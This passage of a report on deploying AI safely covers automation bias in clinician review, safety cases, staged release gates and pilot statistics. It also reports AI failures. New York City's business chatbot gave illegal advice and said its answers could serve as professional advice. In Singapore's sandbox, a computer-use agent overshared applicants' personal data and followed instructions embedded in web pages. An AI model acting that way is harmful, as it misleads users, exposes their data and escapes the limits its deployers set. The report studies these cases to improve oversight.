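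In one of the framework's cases, the Hong Kong firm Terminal 3 uses an agent to run its monthly payroll under tight limits. Before each run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer in total. Salaries and bank details stay in a protected part of the system and never reach the agent. The cap on the total would not by itself stop the agent from paying a plausible sum to the wrong person.

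Some actions need a person's confirmation first. IMDA lists high-stakes decisions, unusual behaviour and anything irreversible, such as deleting data, sending a message or making a payment. If the system can't reach an approver, it should refuse the action. Dayos, a software company, sorted its internal IT requests by the severity of a mistake, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets and access requests, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. People handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

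Dayos treats everything in the first group as fully reversible, which is doubtful for access requests. Staff can withdraw access from the wrong person, but they cannot take back files the person has already copied.

Asking for confirmation too often makes people approve without reading. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, therefore needs no approval to read files, but asks before it changes them or runs a command. It explains complex commands in plain language, so a user can see, for instance, that a command copies a database without altering it. If a command looks suspicious, the system can ask again even if the user has approved similar ones.

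### Whether reviewers catch errors

Human review has the same problem as confirmation. People tend to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it, which researchers call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort.

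Doctors also miss errors when they review AI drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one doctor fixed all four. Yet 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy. If Changi's tool drafted too long an interval for 1 patient in 200, and the clinicians checking it also missed two-thirds of these errors, about 1 patient in 300 would leave with the wrong date.

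Training in AI use does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. About 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors who received sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%. The score covers all six cases, so the drop on the three flawed ones was probably larger. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

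Citations meant to help a reviewer check an answer can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In Chanda and colleagues' study, 46 physicians, nearly all of them qualified dermatologists, answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own mistakes and abandoned 23 right answers. When CORA was wrong and a physician had been right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. These numbers are small, and doctors who already doubted their answer may have been more willing to accept a citation.

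Human review worked much better in other studies. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists read cases with and without an AI tool. The tool was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, but only 12 met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

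Study conditions may explain part of the difference. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. Those four all had experts doing tasks from their own work, while many of the nine used online workers with little reason to be careful. Pathologists presumably also had the tissue images in front of them, whereas a doctor editing a drafted message may have to search the patient's record for a fact that the draft left out.

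Laboratory results could also overstate how well people will catch errors at work. In the simulations, roughly a fifth to a half of the cases contained errors. A clinician who sees one bad draft in 200 may stop looking for errors.

### What helps a reviewer

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of a remedy for automation bias with 72 doctors trained in AI. Three of the six ChatGPT recommendations they could consult contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light signal and score based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial cannot separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the traffic-light signal. The signal could also mislead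 doctors if the three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

Explanations are less reliable. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and image-based explanations did not significantly protect them. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work showing that making people think before they see the answer can reduce over-reliance, but users like such interfaces less. Experience also helps. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study of 27 radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

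If a colonoscopy tool showed the source sentence beside each fact, a clinician could more easily catch a wrong polyp size. This would help little when the model had overlooked a polyp, because there would be no fact to check. *For the record* notes that omissions may be especially hard to spot. The screen could instead list every specimen in the pathology report, and ordinary code could mark any that the summary left out.

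The argument that human review is often nominal rests largely on reviewers' working conditions. An organisation usually buys an application to save time, and careful checking uses up some of the time saved. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each drafted note. At that rate, forty notes would take three hours. A hospital that gives its doctors 30 seconds per note has only nominal review, but it can still blame the doctor when something goes wrong.

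The case for review is that people catch many errors when they have the means. According to work cited in *From model failure to system harm*, reviewers need enough knowledge to judge the output, room to think, authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene. The better results in pathology and note-taking fit this view. But the planted errors lowered the Pakistani doctors' scores even though the doctors had about 12 minutes per case and were free to ignore the advice. Time and authority are probably necessary but not always enough.

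*VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs validation like any other. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take, since few overrides and fast approvals may mean reviewers are approving outputs without checking them. Few overrides could also mean the agent is nearly always right. A hospital can tell the two apart by adding drafts with known errors to the review queue and counting how many the clinicians correct, provided that it removes every planted draft before it can reach a patient.

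## The safety case for a deployed application

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. A hospital that has listed its colonoscopy tool's hazards, tested the tool and added safeguards still has to explain why these steps make the tool safe enough to use, and it can do so in a safety case. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, the protocol for a study of AI in ambulance services, likens a safety case to the discussion in a research paper. It contrasts safety cases with compliance, where people assume a technology is safe because its makers followed certain technical standards.

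Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how other British industries followed after disasters, including offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. With a safety case, the regulator sets a goal, and the organisation that builds or runs the system decides how to meet it and must show that it has done so. Detailed rules tend to fall behind in industries that change quickly, which is one reason researchers now want to use safety cases for AI.

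### Drawing the argument

Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of symbols explained in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). The engineer starts with a claim, which GSN calls a goal, and states the context in which it holds. A strategy explains how smaller claims together support the main one. The engineer keeps dividing claims until each can be supported directly by evidence, which GSN calls a solution, and records any assumptions.

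The table shows one branch of a safety case for a tool like Changi General Hospital's. The limits come from the illustrative criteria set earlier, and the test results are invented.

| Element | Symbol | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Rectangle | The tool is acceptably safe for drafting follow-up intervals |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Adults whose doctor examined the whole bowel and removed every polyp; American guidelines; a gastroenterologist confirms each draft |
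| Strategy | Parallelogram | Show that the hospital has controlled each hazard in its log |
| Claim A | Rectangle | At most 1 patient in 2,000 leaves with an interval that is too long |
| Claim B, supporting A | Rectangle | The draft interval is too long for at most 1 patient in 200 |
| Evidence for B | Circle | No overlong drafts in a random sample of 600 patients |
| Claim C, supporting A | Rectangle | Clinicians correct at least 90% of overlong drafts |
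| Evidence for C | Circle | Clinicians corrected 96 of 100 planted errors |
| Assumption behind C | Oval marked "A" | Real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones |

Claim A follows from B and C by multiplication. A complete case would also have branches for mixed-up records, needless early colonoscopies and the other hazards.

If the hospital never runs the trial with planted errors, claim C has no evidence, and GSN marks it with a diamond to show that the argument is unfinished. The tool's test results are unchanged, but claim A no longer follows, because clinicians might miss as many errors as the doctors editing patient messages did. The main claim fails too, because its strategy depends on controlling every hazard.

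The hospital could run the trial, or it could weaken claim A to 1 in 200 and ask whoever approves the tool to accept that risk. It could also try to show that the tool needs no help from clinicians, which by the rule of three would take about 6,000 patients with no overlong drafts.

An argument can also fail when all the evidence is there. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published safety case framework for offering only evidence for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence proves the claim. In the colonoscopy case, the 600 patients support claim B only if future reports resemble theirs. The hospital would have to argue this separately, for example by showing that the sample covered every laboratory that sends it reports.

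### Three methods from York

Writing a safety case takes a lot of work, and copying the argument for another product can be dangerous if the products differ in an important way. Researchers at the University of York therefore publish argument patterns, which are templates with blanks for the details of a particular system.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for assuring the safety of a single machine-learning component. Paterson and colleagues illustrate it with software that detects road signs for a self-driving car. If the software misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. If it applies a sign meant for a motorway exit to the main carriageway, the car may stop abruptly in fast traffic.

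| AMLAS stage | What it takes in | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The whole system's safety requirements, the component's role and its setting | The limits within which the safety claim holds, and the requirements the component must meet |
| 2. Requirements | Requirements written without machine learning in mind | Equivalent requirements for a model, such as accuracy and robustness |
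| 3. Data | The model's requirements | Justified data for training, validation and testing |
| 4. Learning | The data and a training method | A candidate model |
| 5. Verification | The candidate model and inputs it has not seen | Evidence of whether it meets its requirements |
| 6. Deployment | The verified model and the system around it | Evidence of whether the system's safety requirements still hold in operation |

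Each stage also produces part of the written argument, and these parts together make up the component's safety case. Teams often have to return to an earlier stage. For example, if verification shows that the software misses signs in heavy rain, the team may need to change the robustness requirements and collect more pictures taken in rain.

AMLAS starts from existing requirements for the whole system. A second method, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), can supply them. SACE takes a description of the system and its setting and produces hazardous scenarios, safety requirements that address them, and an argument that the system will stay safe within its intended operating context and if it leaves that context.

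Habli and colleagues give the example of a satellite that uses a neural network to spot wildfires. If the network is wrong, emergency services could miss a real fire or rush to one that does not exist. The engineers therefore required the system to identify 95% of the active fires that its instrument captures, locate each to within 200 metres and send an alert within three hours of the fire starting. They also capped false alarms at the existing alert service's average of 52 a month.

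Engineers also need to know how people actually work in the setting. In intensive care, nurses should have a written prescription before they start an infusion, but in an emergency a doctor may give the instruction verbally and write the prescription later. An AI system that required an electronic prescription first would follow the official procedure but could delay urgent treatment.

The BIG argument (Balanced, Integrated and Grounded) places an ethics argument above the system and model arguments. The ethics argument uses the expected benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy to argue that all three are distributed fairly among everyone affected. This includes showing that no group bears risk without any benefit. A colonoscopy tool that recalled patients too early might fail to meet this condition, because people on the waiting list would wait longer and gain nothing.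 Habli and colleagues acknowledge that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements.

### When nobody can inspect the model

Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for traditional machine learning, such as networks that classify images, not for large language models. A hospital that rents a language model can define its role, set requirements and test it on the hospital's own reports. But it usually can't examine the original training data or the training process, which AMLAS covers in stages 3 and 4. It also can't be sure the test cases weren't in the training data. Private patient records are unlikely to be there, but published case reports may well be.

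Access to the weights helps less than one might expect. The London team has Phi-4's weights, but the weights don't record which texts Microsoft used in training.

The BIG argument has a separate part for general-purpose models, in which the developer's tests and red-teaming support claims about dangerous capabilities and the controls on them. The deployer can link this part to its own argument about the model's specific job. That argument should also justify any use of retrieval, according to McDermid and colleagues. For a hospital that uses a model to count polyps, the developer's evidence that the model resists hostile instructions may be useful, but evidence that it won't help make a biological weapon is irrelevant to whether it counts correctly.

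A builder can also design the application so that less depends on the model. Habli and colleagues describe a drone whose AI keeps it stable while a simpler monitor blocks any unexpectedly large change of direction. Because the monitor limits what a bad output can do, the builder may have to prove less about the AI. The London colonoscopy system applies the guideline in ordinary code, so only the extraction of facts depends on a model that engineers can't fully inspect.

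In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) address this problem for safety engineers who build closed models into safety-critical products. They argue that these models can be developed in ways too complex for established assurance methods, which rely on a specific context. They appraise existing methods, build on the BIG argument and set out considerations for both the model and its use. They also restate several open problems, so the paper helps a deployer structure the safety argument but does not replace the evidence the deployer cannot obtain.

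*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by the same three researchers, argues that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and not merely because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. The paper focuses on developers of the most capable models, but its argument also raises a problem for anyone who deploys a closed model. A hospital that rents one, for example, has little except tests to rely on.

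How much this matters depends on how low a failure rate the deployer claims. The hospital can support claim B with 600 clean results, but a claim of one failure in a million would need about three million, and engineers usually support such claims with knowledge of the design. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) expect some uncertainty to remain in any safety case for a complex AI system, and want whoever writes the case to be open about how strong its claims are. A deployer renting a model could start by listing the missing training evidence as a limitation of its safety case.

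### England's two linked safety cases

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has had two safety standards for health software since 2009. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the product. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley et al., 2025) explains that a manufacturer can reuse one safety case for all its customers, while every deploying organisation has to write one for its own circumstances. Clinical safety officers, who are clinicians with training in digital safety, carry out the assessments for both manufacturers and deploying organisations.

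AI note-taking tools show why the manufacturer's safety case and the hospital's depend on each other. These tools, which the NHS calls ambient voice technology, listen to a consultation and draft the medical record. Suppose the manufacturer's hazard log lists the risk that a note omits a drug allergy, and the safeguard is that the doctor reviews the note before filing it. The manufacturer can design a good screen for the review, but it can't give the doctor time to read the note. Its case therefore assumes that the reviews work, which only the hospital can test. If the hospital's case just cites the manufacturer's, nobody has tested that assumption.

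NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to ask the supplier for its DCB0129 safety case report, then prepare their own safety case, hazard log and monitoring framework. Suppliers are not exempt during pilots, which may last no more than four months. NHS England also keeps a registry of suppliers, but they certify themselves, and it makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete.

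The standards apply whether or not a tool is legally a medical device. In July 2026, Britain's medicines and devices regulator confirmed that some tools that only transcribe and summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices, while tools intended to support diagnosis or treatment are. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter explaining the decision, reminds hospital boards that they remain responsible for safe deployment either way. The two safety cases may be the most thorough safety argument anyone writes for a simple note-taking tool.

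The current versions of both standards date from 2018. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health bodies must "have regard to" them, a weaker duty than having to comply. Two recent changes in the law allow future versions to require compliance, including by IT suppliers. NHS England held 11 focus groups in 2025, and all of them identified serious gaps in the standards, including in AI governance. It then consulted on revisions from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards*, and plans to publish a summary of the responses with its proposals.

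### Paperwork, bias and missing evidence

Many NHS organisations cannot produce the safety cases that the standards require. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 of them in early 2025 and received 204 replies. Among the deployments with assurance data, 17.3% had both safety cases, about 13% had one and about 70% had neither. These figures cover digital health products of every kind, not just AI. They also measure whether the documents exist, not whether the products are safe.

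The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates risks to patients in England, studied hospital prescribing software in *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration* (2026). It found that nobody oversees or enforces the standards nationally, and that clinical safety officers may lack the time to do their job. Flashman (2026), in *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards*, supports the two standards but thinks that in practice organisations treat them as documents to complete for procurement.

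Safety engineers have known for years that safety cases can become a bureaucratic exercise. Habli and colleagues cite the review that drew attention to this problem after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. They reply that a safety case should be a continuing way of thinking about safety, not just a report. This is good advice, but an organisation with one overworked safety officer may still produce only a report.

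Confirmation bias is harder to fix by adding staff. A team that has to argue that its product is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and to stop looking once the argument seems complete. Feakins and colleagues discuss a related objection from Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases make AI developers reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They answer that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. But a team that does this can still choose what evidence to collect with the conclusion in mind.

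There is also no good evidence that safety cases reduce harm. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries adopt them because they seem sensible, without conclusive proof that they work. A researcher could compare incidents in NHS deployments with and without safety cases, but this would require reliable incident reports. HSSIB found that the NHS does not reliably capture safety problems with prescribing software. HSSIB has similar doubts about AI note-taking and began an investigation in August 2026, according to HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026). The law firm Mills & Reeve expects the report in summer 2027, according to its briefing *AVT* (2026).

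The lack of proof means a safety case should not be treated as a guarantee, but it is a weak reason to do without one. In the colonoscopy example, writing out the argument exposed the missing trial, which a reader could easily have overlooked in a list of good test scores. This benefit depends on somebody looking for gaps, and an outsider has less reason to overlook them. HSSIB wants NHS England and the health department to develop external, expert-led assurance for prescribing software. It also wants the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, to include continued compliance with DCB0160 in its assessments. Reviewers may be scarce, though. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists the capacity to review safety cases as a main challenge in using them for the most capable models.

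A team can also write objections into the case. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a specific reason why a claim might be false. One defeater for claim C is that the clinicians knew they were in a trial and read more carefully than usual. The hospital could answer it by planting errors in the ordinary review queue instead of in a trial. If it can't, the defeater stays in the case, where the person who approves the tool will see it.

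*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) cites several projects that use language models to find defeaters, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) works towards automatic review of whole safety cases. Finding defeaters seems the safer use, because an engineer can dismiss a silly objection in a few minutes, but a hospital may release an unsafe tool if a model wrongly approves a case.

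## Moving from pilot to production

A pilot is a small-scale trial of an application before it enters production, meaning ordinary use as a service. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a survey report, describes a typical pilot as a few months' work by a small team, using cleaned data and isolated from the organisation's other systems. An application that did well under those conditions can fail in production even if nobody has changed it.

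Suppose three gastroenterologists at Changi General Hospital volunteered to pilot the colonoscopy tool, gave it clear reports and read every draft carefully. In production, the whole department would use it, including doctors who distrust it and doctors who trust it too much, and nobody in a busy clinic would read each draft as carefully as the volunteers did. The tool would receive whatever reports the hospital has, including poor scans and reports that the laboratory later corrects. It might also send its intervals straight to the booking system, where a mismatched patient number could assign a correct interval to the wrong patient.

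A pilot can also be too small to reveal rare errors. If the draft interval is too long for 1 patient in 200, a pilot with 100 patients will probably show no such error, but a service that handles 10,000 patients a year would make about 50.

### Release stages and gates

Organisations can limit the damage by releasing an application in stages. Between stages, named people decide at a release gate whether the application can reach more users or do more. The table sets out five stages for a tool like Changi's, with illustrative conditions and signatories.

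| Stage | Evidence it yields | Gate to the next stage | Who signs | Condition for going back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Error rates on old reports with known answers | The tool meets every acceptance criterion on cases the team had set aside | Lead tester and clinical safety officer | Any criterion fails; the team repairs the tool and tests it on fresh cases |
| Silent running | How the tool copes with today's reports and live connections | It meets the same criteria on consecutive patients | Clinical safety officer and head of IT | Reports go missing, or a new kind of error appears |
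| Selected users, full review | What clinicians do with the drafts | Clinicians correct at least 90 of 100 planted errors | Head of gastroenterology | Clinicians miss more errors than the criterion allows |
| Small share of patients | Errors and delays in ordinary work | Wrong bookings are no more common than among other patients | Medical director | Wrong bookings exceed the limit, or two patients' records get mixed up |
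| Wider release | Rare failures and differences between clinics | Each new clinic passes its own short check | Medical director and head of that clinic | Errors at a clinic exceed the limit; that clinic returns to full review |

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the tool processes each new patient's reports while clinicians work as usual without seeing its answers. Staff then compare the tool's answers with the clinicians' decisions. A disagreement does not show which was wrong. In London, the tool followed the guideline more often than the clinicians' bookings did, so a hospital that treated the bookings as correct would have wrongly marked the tool down for at least 14% of patients. A third doctor who doesn't know which answer came from the tool can settle such cases.

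Silent running can't show whether clinicians would catch the tool's mistakes, because they never see its drafts. At the next stage, a few clinicians use the tool and a second person checks everything they approve. This is expensive, and the first users are often volunteers, who may be more careful or more enthusiastic than their colleagues.

The hospital could then use the tool for one patient in 20 and drop the second check for most of those patients. It can compare the tool's patients fairly with the rest if it picks them at random, but if doctors choose them, the tool will probably get the simple cases.

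An organization can return to its old process only while it can still run that process. A hospital that has already reassigned the staff who set intervals by hand will be tempted to keep a faulty tool running. The hospital also needs a list of every patient the tool has handled, because switching the tool off doesn't help a patient who has already gone home with a ten-year interval.

Passing a gate can give an agent more permissions instead of more users. A booking agent might at first only propose appointments, then make them with a clerk's approval, and later make them alone where the clerk can easily undo a mistake.

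Five stages would be excessive for a tool that drafts agendas for internal meetings. They also take time, and Deloitte warns that projects planned for three months can already stretch to 18 when the application is hard to connect to other systems. Some form of limited release seems to be common, though. Nearly half of the live applications in AI Verify Foundation's pilot had one.

### How many pilots reach production

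In August and September 2025, Deloitte asked 3,235 senior managers in 24 countries what percentage of their organisation's AI experiments had moved into production. A quarter estimated 40% or more. The News International's *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026) wrongly presents that quarter of managers as a quarter of pilots. Deloitte's result is consistent with an average anywhere from 10% of pilots, if the other three-quarters of organisations had moved none, to nearly 55%, if a quarter had moved all their pilots and the rest had each moved just under 40%.

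More than half of Deloitte's respondents (54%) expected to reach the 40% mark within three to six months. A later McKinsey survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), counted organisations by phase instead of counting pilots. Among organisations that use AI, 22% were experimenting, 34% were piloting and 44% had at least begun to scale it up. The share scaling up was 38% a year earlier, according to Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026). The survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. An organisation in the scaling phase may still have abandoned most of its pilots, so the 44% isn't a success rate for pilots either.

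Reaching production also doesn't guarantee a benefit. Only 37% of McKinsey's respondents attributed any effect on operating profit to AI, about the same as the year before. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms were using AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

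The best-known figure, which is much bleaker, comes from Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops technical standards for networks of AI agents. In *The GenAI Divide*, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote that 95% of organisations were getting zero return from generative AI. The press reported this as a failure rate for pilots, as in the headline of Estrada's *MIT report* (2025). Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) observes that investors took the report as a verdict on AI as a whole, although that was not quite its conclusion.

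Challapally and colleagues interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. The 95% figure seems to come from their results for task-specific tools. About 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully implemented one. A tool counted as a success only if users or executives said it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit.

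If all three percentages refer to the same organisations, 75% of those that ran a pilot failed, and most of the 95% had never run one. Challapally and colleagues calculated a success rate for pilots of general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which 50% of organisations had piloted and 40% had implemented. They gave the rate as about 83%, although 40 divided by 50 is 80%. They also reported that about 67% of pilots with outside partners reached deployment, compared with about 33% of internal ones, which is hard to reconcile with a failure rate of 95%.

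Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, read the report several times without finding where the 95% came from. He also pointed out that a tool could fall short of the report's definition of success and still bring some return, and called on the group to release its data or retract the report. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) quotes him and adds that the report promotes the kind of technology NANDA develops. Raynovich has a competing interest, since his firm is building its own database of successful AI projects. But readers can check the arithmetic without trusting either side, and it does not support the headline. Challapally and colleagues call their figures only "directionally accurate".

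None of these surveys measured safety. When Challapally and colleagues asked what kept pilots from growing, the most common barrier was unwillingness to adopt new tools, followed by concerns about the quality of the output. Only the second has much to do with harm. A pilot can also stop because it costs too much or doesn't fit the way people work. If Changi stopped its tool at a gate because too many intervals were too long, Deloitte would count the tool as an experiment that never reached production, even though the gate had protected patients. Deloitte would also count a harmful application that went live as a success.

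### New York City's business chatbot

New York City released a chatbot for business owners in October 2023 as part of MyCity, an overhaul of its digital services. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages. In March 2024, the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY published an investigation of its answers. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), the chatbot told employers they could take workers' tips, businesses they could refuse cash, and landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Taking tips and refusing cash are illegal in New York, and turning away tenants with vouchers almost always is. The people this advice could harm most, such as waiters and tenants, would never have seen the conversation.

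New York Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online while the city worked on it. The city added a warning not to use the chatbot's responses as legal or professional advice. When a journalist then asked the chatbot whether people could use it for professional business advice, it replied that they could. NYU Tandon's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* quotes the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich, who called the city's approach reckless and said the city was releasing unproven software without oversight.

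Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and suggested cutting it to save money. By 4 February, the city had taken it down and posted a notice that the "beta test has ended", according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000 to build.

The city apparently had no effective check between its own tests and public release. Staff who enforce labour and housing rules could have asked the chatbot a few hundred ordinary questions, or checked every answer it gave to a small group of shop owners. They would very likely have found the errors, since the chatbot got even the minimum wage wrong. Although the city called the product a beta, anyone could use it.

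The city also seems to have had no condition for pulling the chatbot back. It stayed online for about 22 months after the investigation, until a new mayor removed it to save money. Rakesh Malhotra, whose company helped the city with the tool, recalled that every conversation with the commissioner for small businesses had been about "How do we get to yes?" That attitude can help a project past practical obstacles, but a gate needs someone who is free to refuse approval.

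A New York City law now requires such a body, an Office of Algorithmic Accountability that would assess the risks of the tools city agencies use. It was due by June 2026, but City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign of it in July. Weak control also extended beyond the chatbot. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that the city had managed the whole MyCity system poorly, after spending $100 million on it.

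### Singapore's sandbox for computer-use agents

Singapore's government took a more cautious route with computer-use agents, which operate websites by looking at images of the screen and then clicking and typing. In August 2025, three government agencies and Google opened a sandbox (a controlled setting for trying out new technology) for these agents and ran it for about four months. Google gave the agencies early access to its Project Mariner tool, according to *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Google Cloud's AI Asia Event*, which announced the plan.

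The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) describes three uses, chosen to cover different levels of risk. In the first, an agent checked government websites and found the faults testers had planted, such as inactive pages and filler text. A mistake would mostly waste an engineer's time. In the second, agents tested the safety of chatbots by sending them many prompts. A mistake could lead to the release of an unsafe chatbot. In the third, an agent helped people apply for social assistance, where a mistake could cost someone money or expose their personal details.

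The agents could do much of the work in all three. Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains But Also Significant Risks* reports that the agents entered the safety-test prompts with nearly full accuracy, even in different languages. At first, though, the model's content filters kept blocking those prompts as harmful, which interrupted the tests. A builder would need to discover such a conflict before relying on the agent.

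The social assistance trial exposed the most serious problems. The testers gave the agent personal information that the application didn't require, to see whether the agent would leave it out. In a significant number of cases, the agent put some of this information into the form, occasionally asking a person first. It also sometimes mistook text on a page for an instruction and went to other, potentially malicious websites. An agent could complete every application and still disclose too much about the applicant, so a test that measured only completed forms would have missed this fault.

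The agencies concluded that organisations should combine controlled tests with gradual release. Because the published summaries give few exact error rates and Google helped run the trial of its own product, the sandbox is better evidence of which failures can occur than of how often they will occur.

### The Swedish mammography trial

A randomised trial gives stronger evidence of how an application affects people. Gommers and colleagues (2026) report one in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. About 106,000 Swedish women attending breast screening were randomly assigned to one of two groups. In the first, two radiologists read each woman's X-ray images, as usual. In the second, an AI system rated the risk in each examination and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most examinations, and two read those with the highest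 ratings.

Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and did not raise more false alarms. Interim results had already shown that AI cut the number of readings by 44%.

Some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers does not prove that women benefit. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a 12% drop that could be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true drop of 12%, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group. This trial was still large enough to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse on this measure, which is what a screening programme short of radiologists most needs to know.

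A trial of this size is worth its cost when harm shows up late, the application will affect a great many people, and nobody can tell from a single output whether the application helped. Breast screening meets all three conditions. The Boston project that copied follow-up dates into a new record system met only the second condition, because staff could check each date against the original document.

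A colonoscopy tool falls in between. A trial that waited for late cancers would take years and need very many patients. A hospital could instead measure the share of patients who leave with too little follow-up. In London, this was 14% with the clinicians and 3% with the tool. If the real difference were that large, a trial with about 100 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the tool only reduced the share to 8%, the trial would need about 420 patients in each group for the same chance. A hospital that already gives the tool to a random share of its patients could collect much of this evidence during the release, subject to ethical approval.

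Long trials suit stable products best. The women in the Swedish trial were screened in 2021 and 2022, and the full results came out in January 2026. If a hospital rents a language model, the developer might withdraw the tested version before a trial of that length is over.

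## Monitoring, incidents and model replacement

Release tests go out of date as incoming data, users' habits and the model itself change, so the deployer has to keep measuring how the application performs. NIST held three workshops on this in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, report that participants lacked trusted standards, were often unsure what to measure, and did not know the plan for responding to an anomaly.

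### What to log

Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose a standard record called MedLog, with nine fields for every request to a model. For a colonoscopy tool, the fields could hold:

- the time and an event number
- the exact model version
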